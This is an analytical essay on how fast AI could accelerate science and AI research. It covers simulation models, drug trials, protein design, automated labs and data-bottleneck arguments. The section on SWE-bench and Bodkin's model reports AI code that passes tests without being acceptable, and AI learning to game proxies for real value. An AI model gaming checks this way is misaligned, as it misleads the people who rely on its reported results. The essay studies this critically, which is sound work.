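The first two rows illustrate what Luuk calls a dilemma for fast takeoff. When good ideas are common, intelligence hardly helps, because anyone can find them. When they are rare, intelligence helps a lot, but mainly because the ordinary researcher gets slower. The superintelligent researcher takes about the same time in both cases, roughly 12 units in one and 13 in the other.

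A perfect chooser needs 902 units in the physical world and 9.4 in the digital one. This gap follows almost directly from the inputs, because the perfect chooser needs about nine tests in both worlds and Luuk set each physical test to use 100 times as many units as a digital one. We can't learn from the simulation how slow physical tests are or how many of them a real problem needs.

The physical results also don't necessarily imply slow progress. If a test takes a month, the ordinary researcher finishes in a little over seven years and the superintelligent one in under ten months. Luuk describes progress in such fields as an explosion in slow motion. Doing seven years of work in ten months would still be a dramatic change, especially if it happened in hundreds of fields at once.

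The maximum of nine depends on Luuk's choice of b = 0.1 for the ordinary researcher. When Luuk tried less able researchers, the superintelligent chooser was up to 55 times as fast as one with b = 0.009 and up to 82 times as fast as one with b = 0.0009. Nobody has measured b for human scientists, so we can't tell from the model which of these gains to expect.

The assumption that b stays the same as problems get harder is also odd. At b = 0.1, a person spots a working idea one time in ten even if only one idea in a billion works. Luuk cites an estimate of 10^33 possible drug-like molecules, and no chemist could pick a working drug from all of them one time in ten. On a very hard problem, b might fall to 0.001 for people and only to 0.5 for a superintelligence, which would then be up to 500 times as fast. This effect doesn't appear in the simulated worlds because they contain at most 1,000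 ideas, so even a researcher who guesses can eventually test them all.

The model also counts only the time spent on tests. If people need a month of planning and analysis for every month of testing, their fifty successes take 44 years instead of 22. An AI that does the same thinking in minutes still takes 4.6 years, so its speed advantage doubles.

None of this removes the minimum time. A project that needs fifty month-long tests in sequence will take at least fifty months, whatever the value of b. This is the more convincing half of Luuk's argument, but it assumes that the number of tests and the length of each are fixed.

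### Running tests in parallel

A laboratory can test many ideas at once. Suppose fifty teams each test a random idea every month, and one idea in ten is productive. The chance that at least one team succeeds in a given month is 99.5%. Fifty successes in sequence then take about 4.2 years, slightly less than the AI with b = 0.9 needs when it tests one idea at a time. Running many tests at once can therefore replace good judgment about which ideas to test, if the tests are cheap enough.

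Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* describes directed evolution. Roughly, biologists make many variants of a protein, measure how well each does a job, keep the best and repeat. They can improve an enzyme this way without understanding exactly why a change helps. Frances Arnold shared a Nobel Prize for the method in 2018.

But testing in parallel still takes at least fifty months if each step depends on the last, as Luuk points out. It helps more when fewer discoveries depend on earlier ones. If the fifty successes are ten separate projects of five steps each, a company that runs all ten at once could finish in about five months.

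Amodei expects most major discoveries in biology to be independent in this way. His central forecast is that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and too many would need to work the first time. These views are consistent if parallel work can multiply total progress but can't shorten a chain of experiments. The forecast is a guess, as Amodei says, and its tenfold speed-up rests mainly on his experience of the field.

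### Learning more from each test

In Luuk's model, each test gives a yes or no about a single idea, but a real experiment can test many ideas at once. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 chemicals kills a bacterium. Testing them one at a time in random order takes about 512 tests on average. A researcher who instead tests a mixture of half the chemicals can rule out 512 with one test, and by repeating this with the remaining chemicals can find the right one in ten tests. Each test eliminates half of the remaining possibilities, which is the limit in Yudkowsky's argument.

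Luuk argues that richer results would make little difference, since the perfect chooser already wastes no tests. But the perfect chooser still has to confirm each idea separately, so an experiment that settled five ideas together would reduce even the minimum number of tests. In the simulations, the gap between b = 0.9 and b = 1 is at most 12%, so there is little left to gain from choosing better. That gap doesn't measure how much an AI would gain from designing better experiments.

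What researchers can learn from an experiment depends on their instruments. Plesa (2026), in *AI for Bio Doesn't Need More Data*, gives the example of a white blood cell chasing bacteria. The best current method for studying the cell measures 20,000 variables but kills it, so biologists get only one snapshot of a cell that constantly reacts to its surroundings. According to Plesa, no existing tool is fast, covers many variables and leaves the cell alive. This supports titotal's point that a large dataset can contain little of the information a researcher needs. Developing better tools is also an obvious target for AI, since Amodei credits new tools with much of biology's past progress.

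A very good reasoner could also skip some of the tests. Luuk's model requires each step to succeed before the next begins, but an engineer who is confident about ten steps can build the whole thing and test it once. If each step is right with probability 0.91, all ten are right 39% of the time. Fifty steps tested in groups of ten then take about 13 months on average, instead of 55 months when tested one at a time. The ordinary researcher, who gets each step right 19% of the time, would almost never get all ten right and so has to keep testing them separately. This makes the AI 20 times as fast as the researcher, more than double Luuk's ceiling.

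This example assumes that testing ten steps together takes no longer than testing one, and that each new attempt has the same chance of success. When a drug fails, it may be hard to tell which of ten assumptions was wrong. The example still shows why small gains in accuracy could matter more than Luuk's model suggests. At 98% accuracy per step, the project takes about six months. The "one-shot" nanotechnology that Quinn mentions is the extreme case, where an AI gets a long series of untested steps right the first time. Even at 99% accuracy per step, the chance of getting 500 such steps right is less than 1%.

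### Simulation and faster tests

If an AI could simulate an experiment accurately, it could get the answer as fast as a computer could run the simulation. Engineers already simulate many tests of aircraft and chips, because they know the relevant physics well and have many past tests to check their programs against.

Protein structure prediction is the best-known example in biology of AI replacing experiments. Finding one protein's structure could take years of laboratory work, and the AI system AlphaFold can now predict many structures from the proteins' sequences. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) cites protein structure prediction as a case where AI spent little or no time at the level of top human experts before far surpassing them. Amodei calls AlphaFold a proof of principle. But AlphaFold learned from a large collection of structures that scientists had determined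 by experiment over decades. It shows that AI can replace further experiments of a familiar kind once there are enough good results to learn from. There are not yet enough results on how most drugs affect a whole body.

A simulation can also be wrong in ways that nobody notices without an experiment. titotal's apple moved convincingly even though its program contained no law of gravity, only what the animators needed. A laboratory can still use an imperfect simulation to discard bad candidates before testing the best ones. In Luuk's terms, this raises b but does not change the minimum time.

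Some systems are hard to predict even when scientists know the exact rules. In a chaotic system, such as three stars orbiting each other, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. If they grow tenfold every week, predicting one week further ahead requires measurements ten times as precise. Amodei therefore expects even very powerful AI to predict such systems only slightly further ahead than people with computers do now.

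The time per test can fall too. Luuk calls fixed test time the model's strongest assumption, and defends it by pointing out that researchers have to develop and check a faster method at the old speed. But they only have to do that once. Suppose an AI spends ten months on a method that cuts each test from a month to three days, the time a workflow described in *High-Throughput Protein Purification* (Colbert, 2026) now takes to get from DNA to a purified protein. The fifty tests then take five months, and the whole project takes 15 months instead of 50. Luuk acknowledges that better instruments could speed up later tests in this way and that the simulation leaves this out.

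Some experiments are slow because the outcome they measure takes a long time to appear. A study of whether a drug extends human life has to wait for people to grow old, unless a measurable marker in the body shows sooner whether the drug works. Amodei thinks a reliable marker of ageing may be what lifespan research needs most. Existing medical records could show which markers are associated with a long life, but not whether a drug that improves a marker also makes people live longer, so the first such drug might still need decades of follow-up.

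## What do laboratories and clinical trials show?

Rentosertib, an experimental drug for lung scarring, is a good test of these arguments because AI helped choose its target and design its molecule, and its developer, Insilico Medicine, has published dates for most of the stages that followed. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually stiffens the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. In September 2026, the company gave the first patient in its Phase 3 trial a dose (Insilico Medicine, 2026). Phase 3 is the large test that usually comes before approval.

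### One drug from start to finish

*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the work began. Insilico's software combined data from patients' tissue with scientific papers and maps of how proteins interact, then ranked the proteins a drug might act on. Among one class of proteins, it ranked TNIK highest, which nobody had studied as a target for this disease. A second program designed molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK.

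Chemists then had to make the most promising molecules and test them. The first ones bound strongly to TNIK, but they barely dissolved, and liver tissue broke them down too quickly. Researchers needed further design and testing to arrive at rentosertib, which they then studied in mice and rats.

The table shows how long each stage took or is scheduled to take. The dates up to 2024 come from company accounts in Springer Nature Communities' *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug* and on Kyodo News PR Wire. The dates after September 2026 come from the schedule Proffitt (2026) reported in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*.

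| Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the target and designing the molecule | 2019 to February 2021 | up to 18 |
| Further tests before human trials | February to November 2021 | 9 |
| First safety trials in people, and preparing for Phase 2 | November 2021 to April 2023 | 17 |
| Phase 2a trial in 71 patients | April 2023 to August 2024 | 16 |
| Between the two trials | August 2024 to September 2026 | 25 |
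| Phase 3 trial in 320 patients | September 2026 to December 2029 | 39 |
| Application and review | December 2029 to September 2030 | 9 |

If the schedule holds, the whole process will take about 11 years. AI mainly shortened the first stage, which took 18 months. Insilico Medicine (2026) says this stage traditionally takes 2.5 to 4 years, while a 2026 review, *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, puts it at 3 to 5 years. AI therefore saved 1 to 3.5 years, and without it the drug would have taken about 12 to 14.5 years. Another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, warns that the 18-month figure comes from the industry.

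Even if AI had finished the first stage in an afternoon, rentosertib would still need more than nine years. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after the design stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

The 25-month gap between the two trials is surprising because it was longer than the design stage and neither trial dosed patients during it. In that time, Insilico published its results, planned the next trial and prepared to sell shares in Hong Kong. The gap would have been longer if the company hadn't decided to skip another mid-sized trial in China, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports. That decision about how much evidence to collect saved time without requiring AI.

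### Where a trial's time goes

Insilico's schedule allows four years for Phase 3 and approval combined. That time can be divided up using Proffitt's dates and the 52 weeks for which each patient takes the drug or a placebo.

| Step | Months | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting patients | 26 | More hospitals, or a trial that needs fewer patients |
| Treating and following the last patient | 12 | An earlier measure of success |
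| Analysing the results | 1 | Automation |
| Preparing the application | 3 | Automation |
| Review by the regulator | 6 | Automation and changed rules |

Recruitment takes more than half the time. Insilico expects to need about 50 hospitals and clinics, so each will enrol one patient every four months on average. The disease is rare, but the American rate that Ren and colleagues cite, 6.8 new cases per 100,000 people a year, would mean about 23,000 new patients a year in the United States. Many won't qualify or won't want to take part, but a trial that needs 320 patients could recruit much faster if more hospitals joined and software searched their records for suitable people.

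A trial of a more effective drug would also need fewer patients. The number required to detect an effect falls with the square of the effect's size, so a drug that works twice as well can be tested on a quarter as many. Recruiting 80 patients instead of 320 at the same pace would take six or seven months. Choosing patients who are especially likely to benefit can also reduce the number needed.

However, small trials are worse at finding side effects. Suppose half of the patients take the drug and it harms one in a hundred of those who take it. A trial of 320 patients would include no cases of harm about 20% of the time, and a trial of 80 about 67% of the time. Better safety predictions could partly make up for this, but regulators would need a long record of correct predictions before they relied on them.

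The length of treatment, 12 months, depends on the disease. Doctors measure how much air a patient can breathe out, and a difference between the treated and untreated groups takes time to appear. In the Phase 2a trial, this measure rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres over 12 weeks in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on a placebo. A gain of about 80 millilitres is usually enough to matter to patients. A useful signal can therefore appear within three months, but the trial had only 18 patients on that dose and 17 on the placebo, and it was too short to show whether the improvement lasts.

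A regulator could approve a drug like this after three months of treatment and require the company to keep following patients. People who would otherwise die waiting might gain years of life, while others would take a drug that turned out not to work. AI can inform that choice with better predictions, but it can't speed up the lung scarring that researchers must observe to learn whether the drug works.

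The covid vaccines show how much of the usual delay can be avoided. In 2020, Pfizer and BioNTech received emergency authorisation in the United States less than five months after starting their main trial, which had more than 40,000 volunteers. Hospitals recruited quickly, the companies overlapped stages that normally follow each other, and regulators gave the application priority. But the trial was also quick because covid was spreading fast, so enough unvaccinated volunteers soon caught it. A vaccine against a rarer infection would have needed more volunteers or a longer wait.

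For rentosertib, the treatment periods in Phases 2 and 3 add up to 64 weeks, or about 15 months of the 11 years of development. The biological minimum is therefore much shorter than the length of drug development suggests. Most of the remaining time goes on recruitment, preparation, paperwork and gaps between stages, which people could shorten if they had enough reason to.

### Fewer failures

AI could save more time by choosing drugs that work than by designing them quickly. Ren and colleagues note that a badly chosen target often leads to failure in Phase 2, years after the choice. If companies try one drug after another for a disease, each attempt takes five years, and one in five succeeds, they will need 25 years on average to find a drug that works. If better predictions raised the success rate to one in two, they would need ten years, even if each attempt still took five. The saving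 would be smaller if several companies were trying different drugs at once.

Insilico tested the reliability of its target predictions by training its models only on data from before a certain date, then checking whether they picked targets that drug companies became interested in later. This avoids waiting years for an answer, but it measures how well the software can predict which targets will interest drug companies, and many of those targets fail.

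Clinical results are better evidence, but they are still scarce. By July 2026, Insilico had named 31 drug candidates. Of these, 13 had permission to enter human trials and one had reached Phase 3, but none has been approved yet. Rentosertib's Phase 2a results are encouraging, but one promising drug can't show whether AI-designed drugs succeed more often than other drugs.

### Designing proteins

Each test is much quicker in protein design than in medicine. Biologists often want a small protein that sticks to a particular target, for example to block a signal that drives a disease. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reported that the company's general-purpose models could design such proteins by reasoning and writing code. GPT-6.2 worked out three-dimensional shapes that might fit five targets. Specialised biology models then supplied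 the sequence of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) for each shape and filtered the candidates.

OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 of the designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. Results varied widely across the five targets, and oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists 18 successes for one target and 8, 5, 3 and 1 for the others.

At an 11% success rate, a laboratory needs to test only 26 designs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds. If one in a thousand worked, it would need to test about 3,000. But the saving depends heavily on the target. If Onava tested about the same number of designs for each target, a laboratory would need to test 10 for the easiest and about 190 for the hardest.

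Laboratories can test hundreds of proteins at once, so a high success rate saves more money than time. It saves a lot of time only if it spares the laboratory another round of design and testing, or if each test is too expensive to run in large numbers.

Specialised models still matter too. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) points out that RFdiffusion, a specialised program from 2023, had a 19% success rate in its original paper, which tested 95 designs against five targets. OpenAI replies that such rates depend on how strictly researchers filter designs beforehand and on what they count as binding. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that either system is better, especially since only three of the five targets were the same for both.

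On a computer benchmark for building proteins around a required feature, OpenAI's best internal model succeeded 43.7% of the time, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion. But OpenAI wrote in an account of its earlier protein work with Retro Biosciences that such benchmarks are often of limited value, because it is unclear whether higher scores make a model more useful in practice.

GPT-6.2 did better when it started from proteins that already worked. It redesigned the binding loops of six small antibodies, and 70% of the 182 new versions bound. Of 272 redesigned fragments from five antibody drugs, 66% still bound. Redesigning a working protein is easier than designing one from nothing, but drug companies often want to improve an existing molecule.

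Binding is also only an early step. As oaoage notes, researchers have yet to test whether the new proteins bind only to their targets, stay stable, have the right biological effect and are safe. The first TNIK molecules also bound well but still needed months of further work.

### Laboratories that run themselves

Robots can shorten the next step, making and measuring each design. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs automated laboratories. GPT-5 planned experiments on making proteins without living cells, robots carried them out, and the model used the results to plan the next batch. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40% compared with the best earlier method. People still prepared the ingredients and loaded the machines.

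The project ran its 36,000 tests in only six rounds. The robots helped mainly by testing many mixtures in each round, about 6,000 on average, which suits a problem where researchers can vary many ingredients independently. The project tested only one protein, so the improved recipe may not work as well for others.

In chemistry, better measurement can speed up the rounds of experiments themselves. An automated laboratory usually mixes chemicals, waits for the reaction to finish and then measures the product. In 2025, Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University reported a system that keeps changing the mixture as it flows through a narrow channel and measures it continuously. When making tiny semiconductor crystals, the system collected at least ten times as much data in the same time. The method works for fast reactions in liquids but would not help with a powder that has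 to bake for a day.

A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, bakes powders to make compounds. Szymanski and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, trying 355 recipes, or about 21 a day. But Leeman and colleagues concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) that A-Lab had found no new materials. They argued that the software's analysis of the X-ray measurements was wrong, and that about two thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less neatly than predicted.

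The dispute matters for takeoff because A-Lab made powders quickly but was much less reliable at identifying what it had made. An automated laboratory that misinterprets its results can repeat the same mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices, and human experts then need months to check its work. Better AI could fix this, since the problem was partly in the interpretation, but in other cases a laboratory would need more precise instruments.

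Hands-on skill is another obstacle where robots aren't available. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 153 novices and found that help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether novices completed a core set of laboratory tasks (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

Sometimes AI can also predict how a long test will end. In *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning* (2020), Attia, Grover and colleagues looked for which of 224 fast-charging methods would wear out a battery least. Running a battery until it fails takes over a month, so they trained a model to predict its lifespan from the first 100 charges and used a second program to choose what to test next. They found good methods in 16 days, whereas testing every method to the end would have taken more than 500 days.

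That is a 30-fold gain, far more than AI has achieved for rentosertib, and part of it came from shortening the test itself. But like AlphaFold, the model depended on earlier experiments, in which researchers ran batteries of the same type until the batteries failed. Researchers would have to repeat those long tests for a new kind of battery that ages differently.

### How much faster could each field go?

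Protein engineering has the most room to speed up. A laboratory that can make and measure a protein in three days, as in the workflow Colbert describes, can complete ten rounds in a month. That is ten times as fast as a team that needs a month per round, before counting any benefit from better designs. This speedup applies to proteins that are useful as soon as they work in a test tube, such as many industrial enzymes.

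Materials research could speed up by a similar amount when the property that matters is quick to measure, such as colour or conductivity. Durability is harder to measure quickly. A manufacturer that needs a coating to survive 20 years outdoors can speed up the test by exposing samples to extra heat and light, but has to know that this causes the same damage as ordinary weather.

For a drug like rentosertib, a large but conceivable acceleration would look like this:

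- AI designs the molecule almost at once, but the tests before human trials still take nine months.
- The first safety trials and Phase 2 take six months each.
- Recruitment for Phase 3 takes six months, and treatment still takes a year.
- Analysis, application and review take two months in total.
- There are no gaps between stages.

The whole process would then take 41 months instead of 133, making it about three times as fast. Most of the gain would come from hospitals, companies and regulators changing how they work. A threefold speed-up is well short of the tenfold one that Amodei expects for biology as a whole, but his forecast includes many discoveries made in parallel. Development of drugs that prevent disease has less room to speed up, because a trial that has to follow healthy people for five years takes at least five years.

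AI could also supply more drugs to test without shortening each trial. If companies started ten times as many trials, they might eventually get ten times as many drugs approved, provided that the drugs were as good and there were enough patients and doctors. But at rentosertib's pace, a drug still needs more than nine years after its design is finished, so if AI produced many excellent candidates in 2027, most would not reach patients until about 2036.

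## Must AI learn from use in the real world?

Doctors and managers rely on judgment built up over years of practice. An AI that had automated AI research would mostly have practised AI research, so it might not be better than people at treating patients, running companies or designing aircraft. Many fast-takeoff forecasts assume that it would be better at these tasks, or that it would catch up within about a year.

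In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) accepts that AI may soon do all of AI research, but doubts that a data centre full of brilliant AI systems, largely cut off from the economy, could work out how to cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a Fortune 500 company. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. Reed thinks that an isolated AI would raise its benchmark scores and appear to approach superintelligence, but that the gains would not carry over to work outside the laboratory.

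### Reed's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. AI can't get good at most tasks without practising them.
2. AI companies don't have the data their models would need to practise most tasks.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help, because for most tasks the relevant data doesn't exist.
4. Simulations can't supply it either.
5. AI companies can therefore get the data only by putting AI to work throughout the economy, which is slow and expensive.

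To support the first step, Reed points to how companies train models now. Mechanize, which builds practice environments for AI, describes an engineer spending a week on each environment to fix a single failure seen in a frontier model. If every skill needs its own week of work, automating AI research won't by itself give AI the other skills.

The second and third steps rest on a thought experiment about how good AI would be at coding if the internet had never existed. Programmers publish their actual work, but people in most other jobs publish only descriptions and advice. Training AI on such text is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. In Reed's example, Claude can write convincing strategy tips for the board game Dominion but isn't much good at choosing a strategy that wins.

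Reed gives two reasons for the fourth step. First, AI researchers can't tell whether an AI is learning the right lessons from a simulation of a task they don't yet understand. Second, some information doesn't exist until people act. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, Reed argues that millions of customers reveal what they want by what they buy, so nobody can simulate their response to a product they have never seen.

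The point about markets is true, but it applies to people as well. No entrepreneur knows in advance what customers will buy, and a superintelligence would only have to guess better than the best of them. The third step is overstated, because hospitals keep records of treatments and outcomes, and companies keep emails, accounts and minutes. Much of the data that Reed calls missing exists but is private, so a company could buy it.

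### Code that passes its tests

Reed's main evidence that scores can mislead comes from coding, where they should be most reliable. In the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, AI models try to fix real problems in open-source software, and a program marks each fix by running tests. To check the marking, researchers recruited four maintainers from three of the software projects. The maintainers reviewed 296 fixes by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, along with 47 human-written fixes that the projects had adopted, without knowing which were which. Most of the AI fixes had passed the tests.

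The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though the projects had adopted all of them, so the researchers adjusted the AI results for this inconsistency. Maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some rejected fixes were merely untidy, but others broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

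The study is good evidence that benchmark scores overstate how useful AI is, but much weaker evidence for a Goodhart singularity, in which scores rise and usefulness doesn't. Acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than scores did, but this estimate is uncertain. The gap falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when the researchers include only models that led the benchmark when they came out. The models also had a single attempt at each fix, whereas a human programmer would revise the code after a reviewer complained. The researchers think better prompting could solve many of the problems.

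The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan sees a similar gap in whole companies. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all of their code, and they release updates somewhat faster, but it is unclear how much their users have benefited. Narayanan adds that people can see immediately that researchers are producing more, but can judge only later how much science has advanced. Researchers may therefore pursue the wrong goal for years without noticing.

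### Skills transfer badly, but learning methods transfer well

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Tom Davidson replies to the data argument. He agrees that trained models generalise poorly, but argues that learning methods generalise well. A neural network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero, the method that produced a superhuman chess player, also produced a superhuman Go player once it had practised Go. Engineers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and controlling robots. Human brains evolved for life on the savannah, yet people use them to learn string theory.

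So automated researchers would need to invent a method that can learn medicine from about as much experience as a person needs, then use it once they had the data. They wouldn't need to learn medicine inside the data centre. Davidson suggests developing such a method on mathematics and coding, then testing it on unfamiliar digital tasks, such as the game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and badly designed government computer systems. Researchers would adjust the method until it transferred well, and use a few real-world tasks as a further check. AI companies have an advantage over evolution because they can test whether skills transfer to tasks like accounting, which played no part in the evolution of human brains.

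Reed anticipates this reply, and doubts that researchers in a data centre could tell good learning methods from bad ones without testing them on varied real problems. Davidson's plan partly addresses this doubt, since software already offers a great variety of problems. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Narayanan argues that AI will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organisations, which limits how fast it can progress. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, asks him what would follow if AI could learn mainly from games and code and then apply what it learned to messier work. Narayanan agrees that this kind of transfer is what to watch for.

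Davidson's examples show that a learning method can work in a new field when there is plenty of data. AlphaZero played millions of games of Go, and the transformer learned about images from enormous collections of them. The plan also needs AI to learn a new field from as little experience as a person does, which neither system did. People learn this way, so it is possible, but Davidson concedes that it's unclear how much language models have improved at learning from limited data. Davidson is unsure that better training methods alone will make AI learn as efficiently as people, and expects that a combination of approaches will, including models that keep learning while they work.

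### Practice in simulated workplaces

AI can also practise on copies of real tasks. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* recounts how AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours of training by playing against itself. A program can simulate chess perfectly because the rules specify everything that can happen in a game.

Simulating a job is harder. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) gives the example of arranging for one company to buy another in a different country with borrowed money. To simulate this work, a data company hires an expert in such deals, who creates the documents, the spreadsheets and the criteria for success. AI companies buy thousands of these simulated workplaces for their models to practise in, and the industry is already worth about $10 billion. AI agents are starting to help build them, including by interviewing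 the experts, so Mechanize's week per environment could shrink a great deal.

However, the model learns to satisfy the expert's criteria, which describe what looks like a good deal to an experienced person, not whether the deal makes money five years later. This practice could make an AI as good as the expert, and the AI could combine the knowledge of many experts. To go far beyond them, it would need results from actual deals, or a simulation accurate enough to predict those results.

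### Is AI research itself easy to measure?

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, used to be one of the best-known sceptics of rapid automation. Reed cites Patel's earlier view that an intelligence explosion would depend on wide deployment, but Patel has since changed position. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) predicts that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027.

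The argument starts from mathematics, where AI went from struggling to add four-digit numbers in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. It did this even though it still shows little sign of asking profound new questions. Patel thinks this weakness matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, and a proof is often valuable mainly for the ideas it leads to. AI companies mostly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and they can find out by experiment without any new theory.

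Cindy Wu, a critic of the essay, objected that choosing good measures is most of the work of building general AI. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that researchers already know several measures that are hard to game. They can test how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters a new video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. Patel argues that a method that improves all of these is probably useful elsewhere, and cites the techniques behind today's reasoning models, which researchers first developed on school mathematics and simple coding problems.

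Patel also helped fund a study of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially, which they could do without expertise in other fields. This is good evidence that not every improvement in data needs a new specialist. But the study compared public collections of training data, so it can't show how AI would learn a job that nobody has recorded.

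Data could also run short within AI research. Chan and colleagues note that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace of progress. Forethought describes two further problems:

- **New techniques come without textbooks.** AI learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs. When AI invents its own replacement, none of that material will exist, so AI might understand the new technique less well than it understood the old one.
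- **There are no better experts to copy.** Companies can pay skilled people to demonstrate a task. Once AI is better than those people, it has to produce better examples by itself, which takes more thought and more computing.

Davidson expects these problems to slow a software intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating, and would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long. If each doubling took 50% longer, the first three in the 17-month example would take 6.8, 5.1 and 3.9 months instead of 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6, so each would still be shorter than the one before. This holds only if the percentage delay stays about the same from one doubling to the next. If better training examples became harder to make with every generation, the acceleration could fade.

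### A forecast that moves by 20 months

In *AI Takeoff*, Ron Bodkin (2026) turns Reed's worry into a forecast and applies it to AI research itself. In the model, a research idea first produces a gain in a small experiment. Some of that gain survives when the company tries the idea at full scale, and some of what survives makes the AI more useful in practice. Bodkin calls the share that survives at full scale "transfer" and uses "validity" to describe how well the measured gain reflects real value.

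Suppose half of a gain survives at full scale and 40% of what survives has real value. The company then gets 20% of the gain it first measured. If its researchers predicted full-scale results so well that 90% survived, it would get 36%. To get more than 40%, it would also have to improve validity, so that a larger share of the surviving gain had real value.

Bodkin expects AI to improve quickly at judging transfer, because a company can check its judgments by running the larger experiment. Judging validity is harder to train, since real value is difficult to measure and an AI may learn to game any proxy for it. The model therefore assumes that for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI's judgment of transfer improves by 3 standard deviations and its judgment of validity by 0.5. If these units reflect the spread among human researchers, improving by 3 standard deviations would move an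 average researcher into the top 0.14%, while improving by 0.5 would move them into the top third.

With these figures, the model predicts that AI will outperform top human experts in February 2029, about 27 months after Bodkin published the model in November 2026. If validity also improves by 3 standard deviations, the date moves to June 2027, about 7 months after publication and close to the AI Futures Project forecast on which Bodkin based the model. The 20-month difference comes entirely from how fast AI gets better at judging real value.

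There is good evidence that AI's judgment improves quickly when researchers can measure the results. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems, while a separate AI wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing for experiments as the best human expert to reach the same score, and each run cost about a thirtieth as much. This computing advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but the models' final scores show no similar acceleration. Sherburn also didn't test whether the gains hold at larger scale, which Bodkin calls transfer.

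There is less evidence on validity. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers largely agreed. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preference 60% of the time, compared with about 77% expected for a human researcher and 50% for guessing. AI is clearly worse at this than at designing experiments with a measurable result. But one score can't show how fast AI is improving, and the researchers' preferences are only an imperfect guide to which projects would turn out well.

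Bodkin is therefore probably right that validity improves more slowly than transfer, but neither benchmark supports a rate of 0.5 over, say, 1.5. The February 2029 date is best read as a test of how much the assumed rate matters. The delay may be modest, because cutting the rate to a sixth postpones the forecast by less than two years.

### Collecting experience from the economy

Even an excellent learner produced by a software intelligence explosion would need something to learn from. Davidson accepts this, so Davidson and Reed disagree largely about how long the learning would take. Davidson guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

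Forethought suggests that for each job, a thousand people could record their screens and wear cameras. After four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from, or about eight 40-year careers. Jobs that only one person does would take longer, because AI would have to follow that person around like an apprentice.

The recordings would contain no result that takes more than four months to appear. They would show which treatment a doctor chose, but not whether the patient was alive five years later. This matters more for surpassing human experts than for matching them, because the experts' habits already reflect what they learned from earlier patients. Old records might supply the missing results.

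Companies might also refuse to share. Many depend on knowledge that their competitors lack, and AI developers currently attract business customers by promising not to train on their data. Davidson thinks developers could offer a very high price, or train a separate AI that only the company providing the data may use. Once one company in an industry had automated its work, its competitors would find it hard to keep refusing. A hospital system or government department faces less competition and could refuse for much longer. Companies are most likely to share if each gets a separate AI, but that AI would learn only from one company's data, which loses much of the benefit.

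### Can many copies learn faster than one?

How quickly AI can learn a job by doing it depends on how soon results arrive and how much the AI can learn from each one. The table gives rough comparisons.

| Work | Time until the result | What one result teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling a small program | Milliseconds | Often which line is wrong |
| Flying a prototype drone | Days | A lot, because engineers can examine what broke |
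| Advertising a product online | Days | Very little, but a company can collect millions of results |
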